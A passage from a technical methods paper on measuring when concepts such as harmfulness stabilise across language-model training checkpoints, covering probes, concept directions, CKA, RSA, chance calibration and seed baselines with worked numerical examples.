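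*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* lists three standard checks for probes: holding out particular words, testing on paraphrases, and swapping words so that surface cues point to the wrong answer. All three also work for concept directions. The prompts used to define a direction should also differ from those used to test it. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) split its test datasets in half to ensure this.

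### Token position and layer

A prompt produces an activation vector at every token, and the choice of token can change which concept one measures. *HARC* (2026), a study of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, measures harmfulness at the instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. In the Llama model, the harmfulness and refusal directions are close at middle depth and furthest apart in the late layers. The tokens after the instruction usually belong to the chat format, which a base model has hardly seen, so the last token of the request is the safer choice for a series of checkpoints that runs from pretraining into post-training.

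The alternative is to average over all the tokens of an answer, which suits traits such as sycophancy that show in how a model replies. Every checkpoint should then be given the same prewritten answers. If each checkpoint generates its own, the comparison mixes differences in the text with differences in the model.

Layers differ just as much. In OLMo2-7B, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that harm becomes readable at about layer 6 for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), layer 13 for direct harmful requests and layer 21 for social stereotypes. The direction also changes with depth. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of 0.76 to 0.92 between self-harm directions at adjacent layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of a network. In one of its models, the gap between the two group means,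 relative to the spread within each group, peaked at layer 14, while a probe kept improving up to layer 27.

Choosing the best layer in the final model and following it back through training favours late checkpoints. Suppose the concept of harm is clearest at layer 12 after 20,000 steps and at layer 18 at the end. Anyone following layer 18 would miss the early version and date the concept too late. The same bias arises when no layer is really better than the others. The highest of 32 noisy scores at the final checkpoint is partly luck, and earlier checkpoints don't share that luck, so the concept seems to improve until the end.

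One can avoid this by fixing a layer in advance, as Bayazit and colleagues did with the middle layer, or by choosing the best layer at each checkpoint using prompts set aside for that purpose. Reporting every layer takes more space but is the most informative. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) reports every layer for five Pythia models and finds that, in every model, layers near the input approached their final state sooner than later ones.

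### Aiming RSA at one concept

Comparing the RDMs of two checkpoints counts every difference between prompts, and most of these have nothing to do with harm. To measure harm specifically with RSA, one can correlate the model's RDM with a hypothesis RDM, which contains the distances expected if only harm mattered. Two prompts with the same harm label get a distance of 0, and two with different labels get 1. This scores each checkpoint without a reference checkpoint.

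Kendall's τ measures how often two tables agree on which of two distances is larger. In the four-prompt example, τ corrected for ties is 0 for harm and 0.82 for topic, even though a probe could separate the harmful prompts perfectly. This is because the closest prompts always share a topic, and in this set they always differ in harm. Keeping only the four distances between a lock prompt and a prescription prompt solves the problem. Prompts with the same harm label are then 20 apart and the others 20.1, so τ for harm is 1. In the version where harm disappeared, the order reverses and τ falls to −1, while linear CKA between the two checkpoints is still 0.9999.

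In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) applied hypothesis RDMs to 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. They studied embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any layer has processed them, so they needed no prompts. One RDM gave two words a distance of 0 if they shared a part of speech and 1 if they didn't. Others used verb classes or dictionary tags. For a baseline, they kept the number and size of the verb classes but filled them with random words. They also compared embedding distances with people's similarity ratings for the 999 word pairs in SimLex.

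Agreement with the SimLex ratings nearly reached its final level within 10,000 steps, about 7% of Pythia's training. In Pythia, agreement with part of speech, verb class and dictionary tags peaked around 15% of training and then settled a little lower. OLMo's results were similar, except that agreement with part of speech kept rising.

Papadimitriou and Prince also correlated each checkpoint's RDM with the final one, which they call convergence RSA. The 100 most frequent words approached their final arrangement faster than the next 100. Rarer words never fully lost the arrangement of their random starting vectors, so even an untrained model has some similarity to the final one. The embeddings also kept moving well after step 20,000. Rare nouns such as "neutrino" drew closer to their plurals. The fit to human ratings had therefore settled while the vectors were still changing. These dates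 concern properties of single words, so they can't carry over to harmfulness in a middle layer.

### Comparing with the previous checkpoint or the final one

Similarity to the previous checkpoint shows how much changed in the last interval, but it hides slow change. Take 41 checkpoints with a cosine of 0.99 between the concept directions in each of the 40 successive pairs. A cosine of 0.99 is a turn of about 8 degrees. If successive turns are unrelated, each one multiplies the cosine with the first direction by 0.99, so the cosine between first and last is

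0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67,

an angle of 48 degrees. A chart of neighbouring pairs would show only a flat line at 0.99.

A direction that never moved could produce the same flat line. If sampling noise alone lowers the cosine between two estimates to 0.99, the first and last checkpoints will also score 0.99. At the other extreme, if the direction turns the same way at every step, after 22 steps it will point almost exactly opposite to where it started.

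Comparing each checkpoint with the final one shows the accumulated change, but it can make steady drift look like convergence. In the example with unrelated turns, the cosine with the final direction rises from 0.67 at the first checkpoint to 0.90 ten checkpoints before the end, and then to 1, even though the direction is turning as fast at the end as at the start. Repeating the comparison with an earlier checkpoint as the reference can reveal this drift. The stabilisation date stays roughly the same if the concept has settled, but moves earlier with the reference if the concept is drifting.

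Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the final one, using linear CKA on what each attention and MLP block (the two parts of a layer) adds to the residual stream. After 20% of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model averaged about 0.8 for MLP blocks and 0.7 for attention, while the 70- and 160-million-parameter models were at around 0.5. For one analysis, they counted a layer as converging early if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training. This threshold can separate layers that converge earlier from those that converge later, but it isn't based on measurement noise, so passing it doesn't show that a layer has stopped changing.

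The reference should be the last post-training checkpoint if the question is about the released model, and the last pretraining checkpoint if it is about the effect of pretraining data. The choice matters because a probe's direction can change between the two. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, at several stages of Olmo's training. The probe directions after SFT, after DPO and in the finished reasoning model had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, but their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

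It is often worth comparing every pair of checkpoints because, as Bernas and colleagues point out, the distance between the first and last checkpoints does not determine the path between them. Forty checkpoints give 780 pairs, and comparing them takes little compute once the activations are on disk.

Uneven spacing is mainly a problem for comparisons with the previous checkpoint. The table uses some of the Olmo 3 steps from *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* and a hypothetical direction that drifts at a constant rate, so that its cosine is multiplied by 0.999 every 1,000 steps.

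| Neighbouring checkpoints | Gap in steps | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 128,000 and 256,000 | 128,000 | 0.880 |
| 512,000 and 1,024,000 | 512,000 | 0.599 |
| 1,300,000 and 1,400,000 | 100,000 | 0.905 |
| 1,412,000 and 1,413,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

On a chart, this would look like a stable start, rapid change in the middle and sudden stabilisation at the end. Using equal gaps removes these apparent phases. So does dividing −ln(cosine) by the number of steps, which gives the same rate in every row, although over very short gaps that rate will be mostly noise. A fixed reference also avoids the problem, because each score is independent of which other checkpoints are loaded.

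### Random seeds

A random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Repeating a run with other seeds shows whether a stabilisation date is typical of the training recipe or specific to one run. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine runs to each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints. Most runs trained similarly, but some were outliers. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) left two of the 410-million-parameter runs out of its averages because their loss had spiked. Runs should be excluded before anyone looks at the concept's results, because excluding them afterwards can make the dates seem more consistent than they are.

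How much CKA varies between seeds depends on what the models learn, so the range measured in one project is a poor guide to the noise in another. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometry problems about cities, with three seeds per setting. Models trained on the same single task could differ substantially by CKA, but models trained on the same two tasks scored at least 0.89 with each other. In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which used 30 seeds, training first on part of an artificial grammar made the models' later representations more alike.

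In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) computed CKA between every pair of layers within a model, then compared the resulting tables across three seeds. They report a correlation above 0.99 between seeds, which means that the same pairs of layers resemble each other in every run. Layer 7 of one run could still be quite unlike layer 7 of another, because this method doesn't directly compare layers from different runs.

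One can compare seeds by finding when the concept stabilises in each run, measured against that run's own final checkpoint. Direction cosines between seeds are not useful, because models that start from different random weights have unrelated coordinates. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that the boundaries between training stages shifted only slightly between seeds of a small model. Most larger open models have only one public run, and the stabilisation time in that run may not apply to others.

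### A rule for declaring stabilisation

A concept has stabilised at the first checkpoint after which its similarity to the reference stays within the spread found by resampling prompts and, where available, seeds. For a concept direction, the procedure is:

1. Fix the checkpoints, prompts, token position, layer and reference in advance.
2. At the reference checkpoint, split the matched prompt pairs into two random halves. Compute a direction from each half and take the cosine between them. Repeat this 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that 95% of these cosines exceed.
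3. At every earlier checkpoint, make the same splits, but take one half's direction from that checkpoint and the other half's from the reference. Record the median cosine.
4. If there are several seeds, repeat steps 2 and 3 in each run and use the lowest threshold for all of them.
5. Find the first checkpoint from which the median never again falls below the threshold. With several seeds, report the range of dates.
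6. Repeat the procedure with an earlier reference and with the control contrast.

Step 3 uses different halves of the prompts because each set of prompts has accidental features. Two directions computed from the same prompts would both reflect those features, making their cosine too high to compare with the threshold.

In a made-up example, the threshold is 0.94 and the medians, taken every 20,000 steps from step 20,000 to step 120,000, are 0.71, 0.88, 0.95, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96. The concept passes the threshold at step 60,000, falls below it at step 80,000, and stays above it from step 100,000, which is therefore the stabilisation date. This means the last measurable change ended between steps 80,000 and 100,000.

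For a probe score or an RSA score against a hypothesis RDM, one can resample the prompts and check whether the difference from the reference checkpoint's score stays within the sampling noise. This does not give a threshold for CKA or for RSA between two checkpoints, because a checkpoint compared with itself scores 1 on any set of prompts. One option is to write every prompt in two wordings and use one wording at each checkpoint. Comparing the two wordings at the reference checkpoint then gives a score below 1 that represents no change.

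The rule is more lenient when the data are poor. Fewer prompts produce a wider spread, which lowers the threshold and makes the stabilisation date earlier, so the threshold and the number of prompts should appear next to the date. Meeting the threshold doesn't prove that the direction represents the intended concept or that the score is better than chance. Testing the score against chance requires a permutation test.

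The rule cannot give a stabilisation date while training is still running, because it depends on checkpoints that don't exist yet. Using the latest checkpoint as the reference would make even a drifting concept seem to converge. A fixed earlier checkpoint, say from 100 billion tokens ago, is better, and can show that the concept hasn't measurably changed since then. But the learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, which slows all change, so a period of little change may be due more to the training schedule than to the concept having stabilised.

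A period of little change also does not predict what comes next. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models with different seeds converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, although the predictions of the smaller models never reconverged. Someone watching only the first convergence would have had no sign of the divergence. Olmo's evaluation-awareness direction shifted even later, after pretraining, when someone applying a rule to pretraining checkpoints could already have judged the direction stable.

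## Correcting scores for chance, sample size and layer search

Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1, but two unrelated sets of activations can score 0.96. Interpreting a score as agreement between two checkpoints therefore requires knowing what score chance would produce with the same number of prompts, layer width and amount of searching among layers.

### Why unrelated activations score high

Suppose X and Y each have n rows, one per prompt, and d columns, and every entry is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Such data are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. Linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), and each part is easy to estimate:

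- YᵀX has d² entries. Each is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers, and its square averages n. The numerator is therefore about nd².
- XᵀX has d diagonal entries, each a sum of n squares and so close to n. Their squares add up to about dn². The squares of the other entries, roughly d² of them, average n and add about nd². So ‖XᵀX‖² is about nd(n + d), and the same goes for ‖YᵀY‖².

Dividing gives

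CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d).

Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 columns, so the score expected by chance is about 0.96 with 150 prompts, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.09 with 40,000. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 78,000 prompts, or 19 per column. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 for random data with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, the value the formula gives.

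Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so each prompt is similar to itself and to almost no other prompt. Both tables of similarities between prompts therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and CKA counts the matching diagonals as agreement.

The same effect inflates the scores of related representations. With Gaussian data, a CKA that would be 0.25 with unlimited prompts is about 0.85 with 1,000 prompts and 4,096 columns. Gröger and colleagues proved that the score approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the true similarity. They call this the width confounder, because it makes wider models seem more alike.

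Real activations are far from isotropic. A few directions, such as topic in the four-prompt example, carry most of the variance, so the activations behave as if they had far fewer columns. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all random re-pairings of the prompts:

chance CKA = √(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (n − 1), with PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the centred similarity table. PR, the participation ratio, is an effective number of directions. It is 20 if 20 directions have equal variance and the rest have none. In the four-prompt example, eigenvalues of 400 and 4 give a PR of 1.02 and a chance CKA of 1.02/3 = 0.34. With 150 prompts and a PR of 20 at both checkpoints, the chance CKA is 0.13 instead of 0.96. For isotropic data, the formula again gives d/(n + d).

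Width stays the same throughout a training run, but PR can change. If PR fell from 60 at an early checkpoint to 20 at the final one, the similarity to the final checkpoint expected by chance would fall from 0.23 to 0.13. Raw CKA would mix that shift with any real change in how the model represents the prompts.

Other measures have different chance scores. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the chance score of Procrustes similarity rose with width, as CKA's did, while RSA's stayed near 0. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance score with n prompts is k/(n − 1), because each of a prompt's k neighbours at one checkpoint has that probability of being among its k neighbours at the other. With k = 10, this is 0.067 for 150 prompts and 0.010 for 1,000, regardless of width.

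Direction cosines have a chance baseline too. A direction computed from randomly labelled prompts mostly follows the directions in which activations vary most. If two checkpoints share those dominant directions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages roughly 1/PR. A PR of 20 therefore gives typical cosines of about ±0.22, compared with ±0.016 for isotropic data with 4,096 columns. A cosine of 0.3 between two harm directions could be little better than chance, and recomputing the directions with shuffled labels would test this.

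### Debiased CKA

Since the inflation comes from the diagonals, one remedy is to leave them out. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two similarity tables with zeros on the diagonal, and let s(·) be the sum of all entries in a table. An unbiased estimate of the numerator of CKA is then

HSICᵤ(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + s(K̃)s(L̃)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2s(K̃L̃)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

where the last two terms in the square brackets take care of centring. Debiased CKA is HSICᵤ(K, L) / √(HSICᵤ(K, K) · HSICᵤ(L, L)). On the random data that had scored 0.976, Tang and colleagues got 0.001. Shi and colleagues showed that its average over random re-pairings is exactly 0, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), or about 0.01 for 150 prompts. Small negative scores are normal.

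Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* how misleading ordinary CKA can be on real data. They compared layers of image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brains. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer, even after they shuffled the recordings so that none matched its image. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still zero for MEG, which is faster but coarser.

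The correction assumes that the columns are complete. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that debiased CKA comes out too low when researchers record only a sample of the units. The expected score is approximately the true one divided by

√((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)),

where γ is the participation ratio with unlimited inputs and Q is the number of units recorded. If someone kept different random sets of 256 columns from two identical representations with γ = 100, the score would be about 0.72 instead of 1. This matters a great deal in neuroscience, but anyone with a model's weights can avoid it by keeping every column.

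### Permutation calibration

Debiasing applies only to CKA. Gröger and colleagues proposed a procedure that works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score for the two representations with the prompts correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that each prompt at one checkpoint is paired with a random prompt at the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
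3. Sort the observed score together with the shuffled ones. For a 5% level, the threshold τ is the value 95% of the way up the list, which with 200 shuffles is the 191st smallest of 201.
4. Compute the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one) / (1 + the number of shuffles). Adding 1 means that it can never be zero. With 200 shuffles the minimum is 1/201, or about 0.005.
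5. Rescale the score as (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), and set negative results to 0. A perfect match still scores 1. If τ is 0.81, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.09/0.19 = 0.47.

The shuffles are fast for CKA, RSA and nearest neighbours because they only rearrange existing tables. Two hundred shuffles of linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on a 2017 graphics card. Procrustes distance takes much longer because every shuffle needs a new singular value decomposition.

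Searching for the best-matching layers requires another correction. Two 32-layer checkpoints have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above their average. The excess grows with the number of pairs, so deeper models seem more alike, which Gröger and colleagues call the depth confounder. To correct for it, they repeat the search on shuffled data. For each shuffle, they apply the same new order of prompts at every layer, recompute the scores for all pairs and keep the maximum. They then set the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum doesn't work, as the result still rose with depth in their simulations.

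The same principle applies to a search for an onset. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) tested a rule for finding the first layer at which a probe can identify which parts of a protein line a pocket. The rule requires five consecutive layers above threshold. The study measured the rule's false-positive rate by shuffling the labels within each protein, refitting the probes and running the whole rule again. Requiring only three layers had led to severe false positives in synthetic data, because errors at neighbouring layers are correlated. Neighbouring checkpoints probably have correlated errors too, so two or three successes in a row are weak evidence of an onset. For harmfulness, one could swap the labels at random within each harmful–harmless pair, refit every probe and count how often the rule still finds an onset.

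The choice of shuffle also determines what the test can show. A free shuffle disrupts agreement on topic, length and style as well as harm, so two checkpoints can score above chance by agreeing on topic alone. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles when inputs come in groups. With matched pairs, one can swap the harmful and harmless prompts within randomly chosen pairs, which leaves the topics in place. In the version of the four-prompt example where harm disappeared, the CKA was 0.9999. Swaps within topics give scores of 0.9999 or 1, so the observed score is no better than chance. With real prompts, this tests agreement on every difference between the two prompts in a pair, including incidental differences in wording.

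### What calibration did to claims about convergence

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that models' representations converge as the models become more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated its main test on 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which they ran on a smaller set of models, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours it hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, and that most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from width and depth. Calibration weakened the trend with capability, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance.

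Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can remove a real trend. The layers with the highest chance scores, those with the largest participation ratio, set the threshold for a layer maximum, and these may not be the layers that match best. If their chance score grows faster with model size than the best match's score does, the calibrated trend can reverse. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, although with only three sizes neither figure is strong evidence alone. In Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When layers were fixed in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

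Researchers also disagree about what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) calibrates layer maxima in the same way. According to Shi and colleagues, it finds global agreement in minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours, so the trees add little evidence of global agreement.

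We therefore still don't know whether overall geometry converges. Debiased CKA is the safest measure to report when comparing a series of checkpoints at a fixed layer. Its chance score is 0 at every layer, and Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06.

### Why beating chance doesn't show stability

Calibration tests whether two representations are unrelated. Two checkpoints from one run are related, because the later weights were trained from the earlier ones. With enough prompts, almost any pair of trained checkpoints will therefore have the smallest possible p-value, whether the concept changed a lot between them or not at all.

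Even separately trained models easily beat a shuffled-prompt baseline. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models, none derived from another, on 200 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. Debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average was still 0.46, so architecture and input text alone produce considerable similarity. Scores for related and unrelated models overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. For a series of checkpoints, the similarity between the untrained model at step 0 and the final model is therefore a more demanding baseline than shuffled prompts.

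CKA between neighbouring checkpoints can hide slow drift, as direction cosines can. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) trained vision networks on one task after another. In all but the earliest stage of the network, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between successive checkpoints and about 0.68 to 0.80, lower but still high, between checkpoints 19 tasks apart.

The table sets out what different null hypotheses can establish about two checkpoints.

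| Null hypothesis | How to test it | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoints are unrelated | Shuffle all the prompts at one checkpoint | They have something in common |
| They don't agree on what separates the prompts in a pair | Exchange prompts within random pairs | They share part of that distinction |
| The concept is the same at both | Compare with two halves of the prompts at one checkpoint | The concept has changed |
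| The concept differs by at least a stated margin | Check whether a confidence interval excludes such a difference | Any change is smaller than the margin |

Positive evidence of stability requires an equivalence test, which checks whether any change is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand. Failing to reject the hypothesis of no change may only mean that there were too few prompts to detect one. For example, if a noise-corrected cosine above 0.95 counts as no meaningful change, a confidence interval from 0.96 to 0.99 supports stability, one from 0.80 to 0.90 shows a change, and one from 0.90 to 0.99 is inconclusive. A sensible margin is the cosine below which a frozen probe starts to lose accuracy.

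### Resampling the prompts

Resampling estimates how much a result depends on the choice of prompts. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance of a difference-of-means direction falls as 1/N, where N is the number of randomly sampled inputs. This helps researchers decide how many prompts to use. If directions from two halves of the prompts have a cosine of 0.94, doubling the number of prompts should raise it to about 0.97, and doubling again to 0.98.

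The amount of noise can differ between checkpoints. Early in training the two groups of prompts may barely separate, so the harm direction is hard to estimate, and a low cosine with the final direction may reflect that alone. A correction devised by Charles Spearman in 1904 allows for this:

corrected cosine = cosine between checkpoints / √(split-half cosine at the first × split-half cosine at the second).

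As in the stabilisation rule, every cosine should come from separate halves of the prompts. If the cosine between checkpoints is 0.85 and the split-half cosines are 0.88 and 0.94, the corrected value is 0.85/0.91 = 0.93, so most of the apparent change was noise. When a split-half cosine is close to 0, the correction becomes unstable and the checkpoint has no measurable direction to compare.

For RSA, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) resamples both the stimuli and the people whose brains were scanned, so that the conclusions extend to new stimuli and new people. Here, prompts can take the place of stimuli, and training runs the place of people. Drawing prompts with replacement inflates the agreement between checkpoints, because a prompt drawn twice is at distance 0 from its copy at both. Leaving out such pairs or drawing subsets without replacement avoids this.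 Prompts written from one template should also be resampled as a group, because they don't provide independent evidence.

### Comparing independently seeded runs

Testing on new prompts does not measure how much the model would have differed if its developers had trained it again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the usual sampling error of the test. Those were accuracy scores, but similarity scores also need a seed baseline. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), models fine-tuned on the same clean data with different seeds had a CKA of 0.890 with each other. The scores of 0.11 to 0.42 found after training on noisy labels are far below that baseline, so they clearly show an effect of the data, whereas a score of 0.89 could result from the change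 of seed alone.

The size of the seed effect depends on which stage of training is repeated. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 one-billion-parameter models to refuse harmful requests and recorded how often each jailbreak prompt got past each model. After Spearman's correction for sampling noise, these rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models with the same pretraining run and different post-training seeds, 0.811 between models with different pretraining seeds, and 0.779 when the pretraining data differed as well. Repeating a run from its original seed on other hardware gave a model that was barely closer to the original than one from a new seed.

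These are correlations of behaviour, so the numbers don't carry over to CKA or direction cosines, but they show why the choice of seeds matters. Suppose the jailbreak profile of an earlier checkpoint, after the same post-training, had a correlation of 0.90 with that of the final one. A new pretraining run would give a lower correlation, but repeating post-training would give a much higher one. Anyone who used pretraining seeds as the standard for "no change" would therefore miss the difference between the two checkpoints. Runs with new pretraining seeds, such as those of *PolyPythias*, are better reserved for checking the training recipe.

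For larger models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests a substitute that takes less compute, the variation in a score among the last few checkpoints of one run. It was meant for benchmark scores and has two weaknesses when applied to stabilisation. If the concept is still drifting, the variation includes the drift. And since the learning rate is usually low at the end of training, late checkpoints may vary less than earlier ones, so ordinary mid-training fluctuations would look like real changes.

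### Measuring control concepts at the same checkpoints

The topic contrast is one control for change in the layer as a whole, and other concepts can also be used as controls. For example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced directions for "humorous" and "impolite" alongside "evil" and "sycophantic" at 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) does something similar with CKA, comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. For each layer it computes

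(1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts).

A ratio above 1 means the representation of harmful prompts changed more. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio was between 1.45 and 2.27 at layers 20 to 26. It also reached 2.21 in the early layers, but 1 − CKA was below 0.035 there, and the study treats those ratios as noise. A ratio should therefore always appear with the two distances used to calculate it.

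The comparison also uses ordinary CKA. If one set of prompts is more varied than the other, that set has a higher participation ratio and a higher chance score, so the same real change produces a smaller 1 − CKA. Debiased CKA and matched pairs would remove most of this difference.

Several controls are better than one, and they should be about as easy to estimate as the safety concept, with similar numbers of prompts and similar split-half cosines. With 19 controls, one can rank the stabilisation dates of all 20 concepts. If harm is no different from the controls, it has a 1 in 20 chance of coming last.

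## How the measures miss real changes and report false ones

In the four-prompt example, each activation vector has one number for topic (±10) and one for harm (±1). Suppose training sets the harm number to 0, so the later checkpoint gives (10, 0) for both lock prompts and (−10, 0) for both prescription prompts. The harmful and harmless prompts on each topic then have identical activations, so a harm probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and neither refitting it nor using a more complex classifier would help.

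Linear CKA between the two checkpoints hardly changes:

CKA = 400² / (√(400² + 4²) · 400) = 400 / 400.02 = 0.99995.

After normalisation, the squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2√(400/404), or about 0.01 out of a maximum of 2. RSA on Euclidean distances is above 0.9999 with Pearson correlation. With Spearman correlation it falls to 0.87, because distances of 20 and 20.1 get different ranks despite the small gap between them. In a larger set of prompts that differ in many other ways, losing such a weak component would barely change the ranks either. Anyone using whole-layer similarity to date when the concept of harm stabilises would therefore miss the change.

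### Why strong directions dominate the score

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how much a single direction counts. They replaced one principal component of a dataset with random noise of the same variance and derived the similarity between the original and the altered version:

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²

NBS ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σλᵢ.

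Here λₖ is the eigenvalue of the replaced component and is proportional to that component's variance. NBS is normalised Bures similarity, and the squared normalised Procrustes distance equals 2 − 2 · NBS. The loss in CKA therefore grows with the square of the component's variance, while the loss in NBS is only proportional to the variance.

Some researchers report the arccosine of NBS, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which magnifies small drops in similarity. After the deletion, this score is 0.94, while NBS is 0.995. But the arccosine magnifies measurement noise in the same way, so it doesn't make the deletion easier to detect.

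Cloos and colleagues also started from random numbers and adjusted them until they were as similar as possible to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Numbers optimised for CKA scored close to the maximum, yet a decoder identified the monkey's task less accurately from them than from the recordings. A Procrustes-based score of 0.5 was enough for good decoding in one dataset, while another required more than 0.8, so no fixed value counts as "high" for every dataset.

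RSA can miss important concepts because they don't always take up much of the variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two features, one simple and one complex. It classified both perfectly on new inputs, and its last layer read both in the same way. Yet the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before, and the complex one for only about 5%. By RSA, networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the simple one, and very different from networks trained only on the complex one.

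The experiments come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024). Learning order is part of the cause, since features that a network learns first tend to take up more variance. Training on the complex feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it. Lampinen et al. report similar biases in transformers. If these biases also hold for safety concepts in large language models, a concept that forms late in training will probably affect whole-layer similarity less than one that forms early, even if the model learns both equally well.

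### Tests of sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues tested the measures on BERT, an early transformer language model. They argued that a good measure should detect changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from the 768-dimensional last layer of BERT base one by one, starting with the weakest. At each stage they measured how accurately a probe could still classify sentences as positive or negative. Its accuracy started at 80%, and guessing gives 50%. They counted a change as detected once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the average distance between networks trained from different seeds.

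| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected a change, only about 23 components remained and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. However, the detection threshold was high because it was based on differences between seeds. Two checkpoints of one run share a seed, so a comparison between them can use a lower threshold, and CKA might then detect the loss sooner.

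PWCCA did best on this test but failed the specificity test, in which Ding and colleagues compared BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network, so a change of seed had more effect than a large change in depth. Under CKA, the two layer 7s were closer to each other than either was to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance fell in between and distinguished layers that were at least four or five positions apart.

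They then checked whether larger distances go with larger differences in accuracy. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two for several sets of language models. The last three rows use accuracy on sentence pairs unlike those in training.

| What varied between the models | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment, by probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
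| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment, by probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

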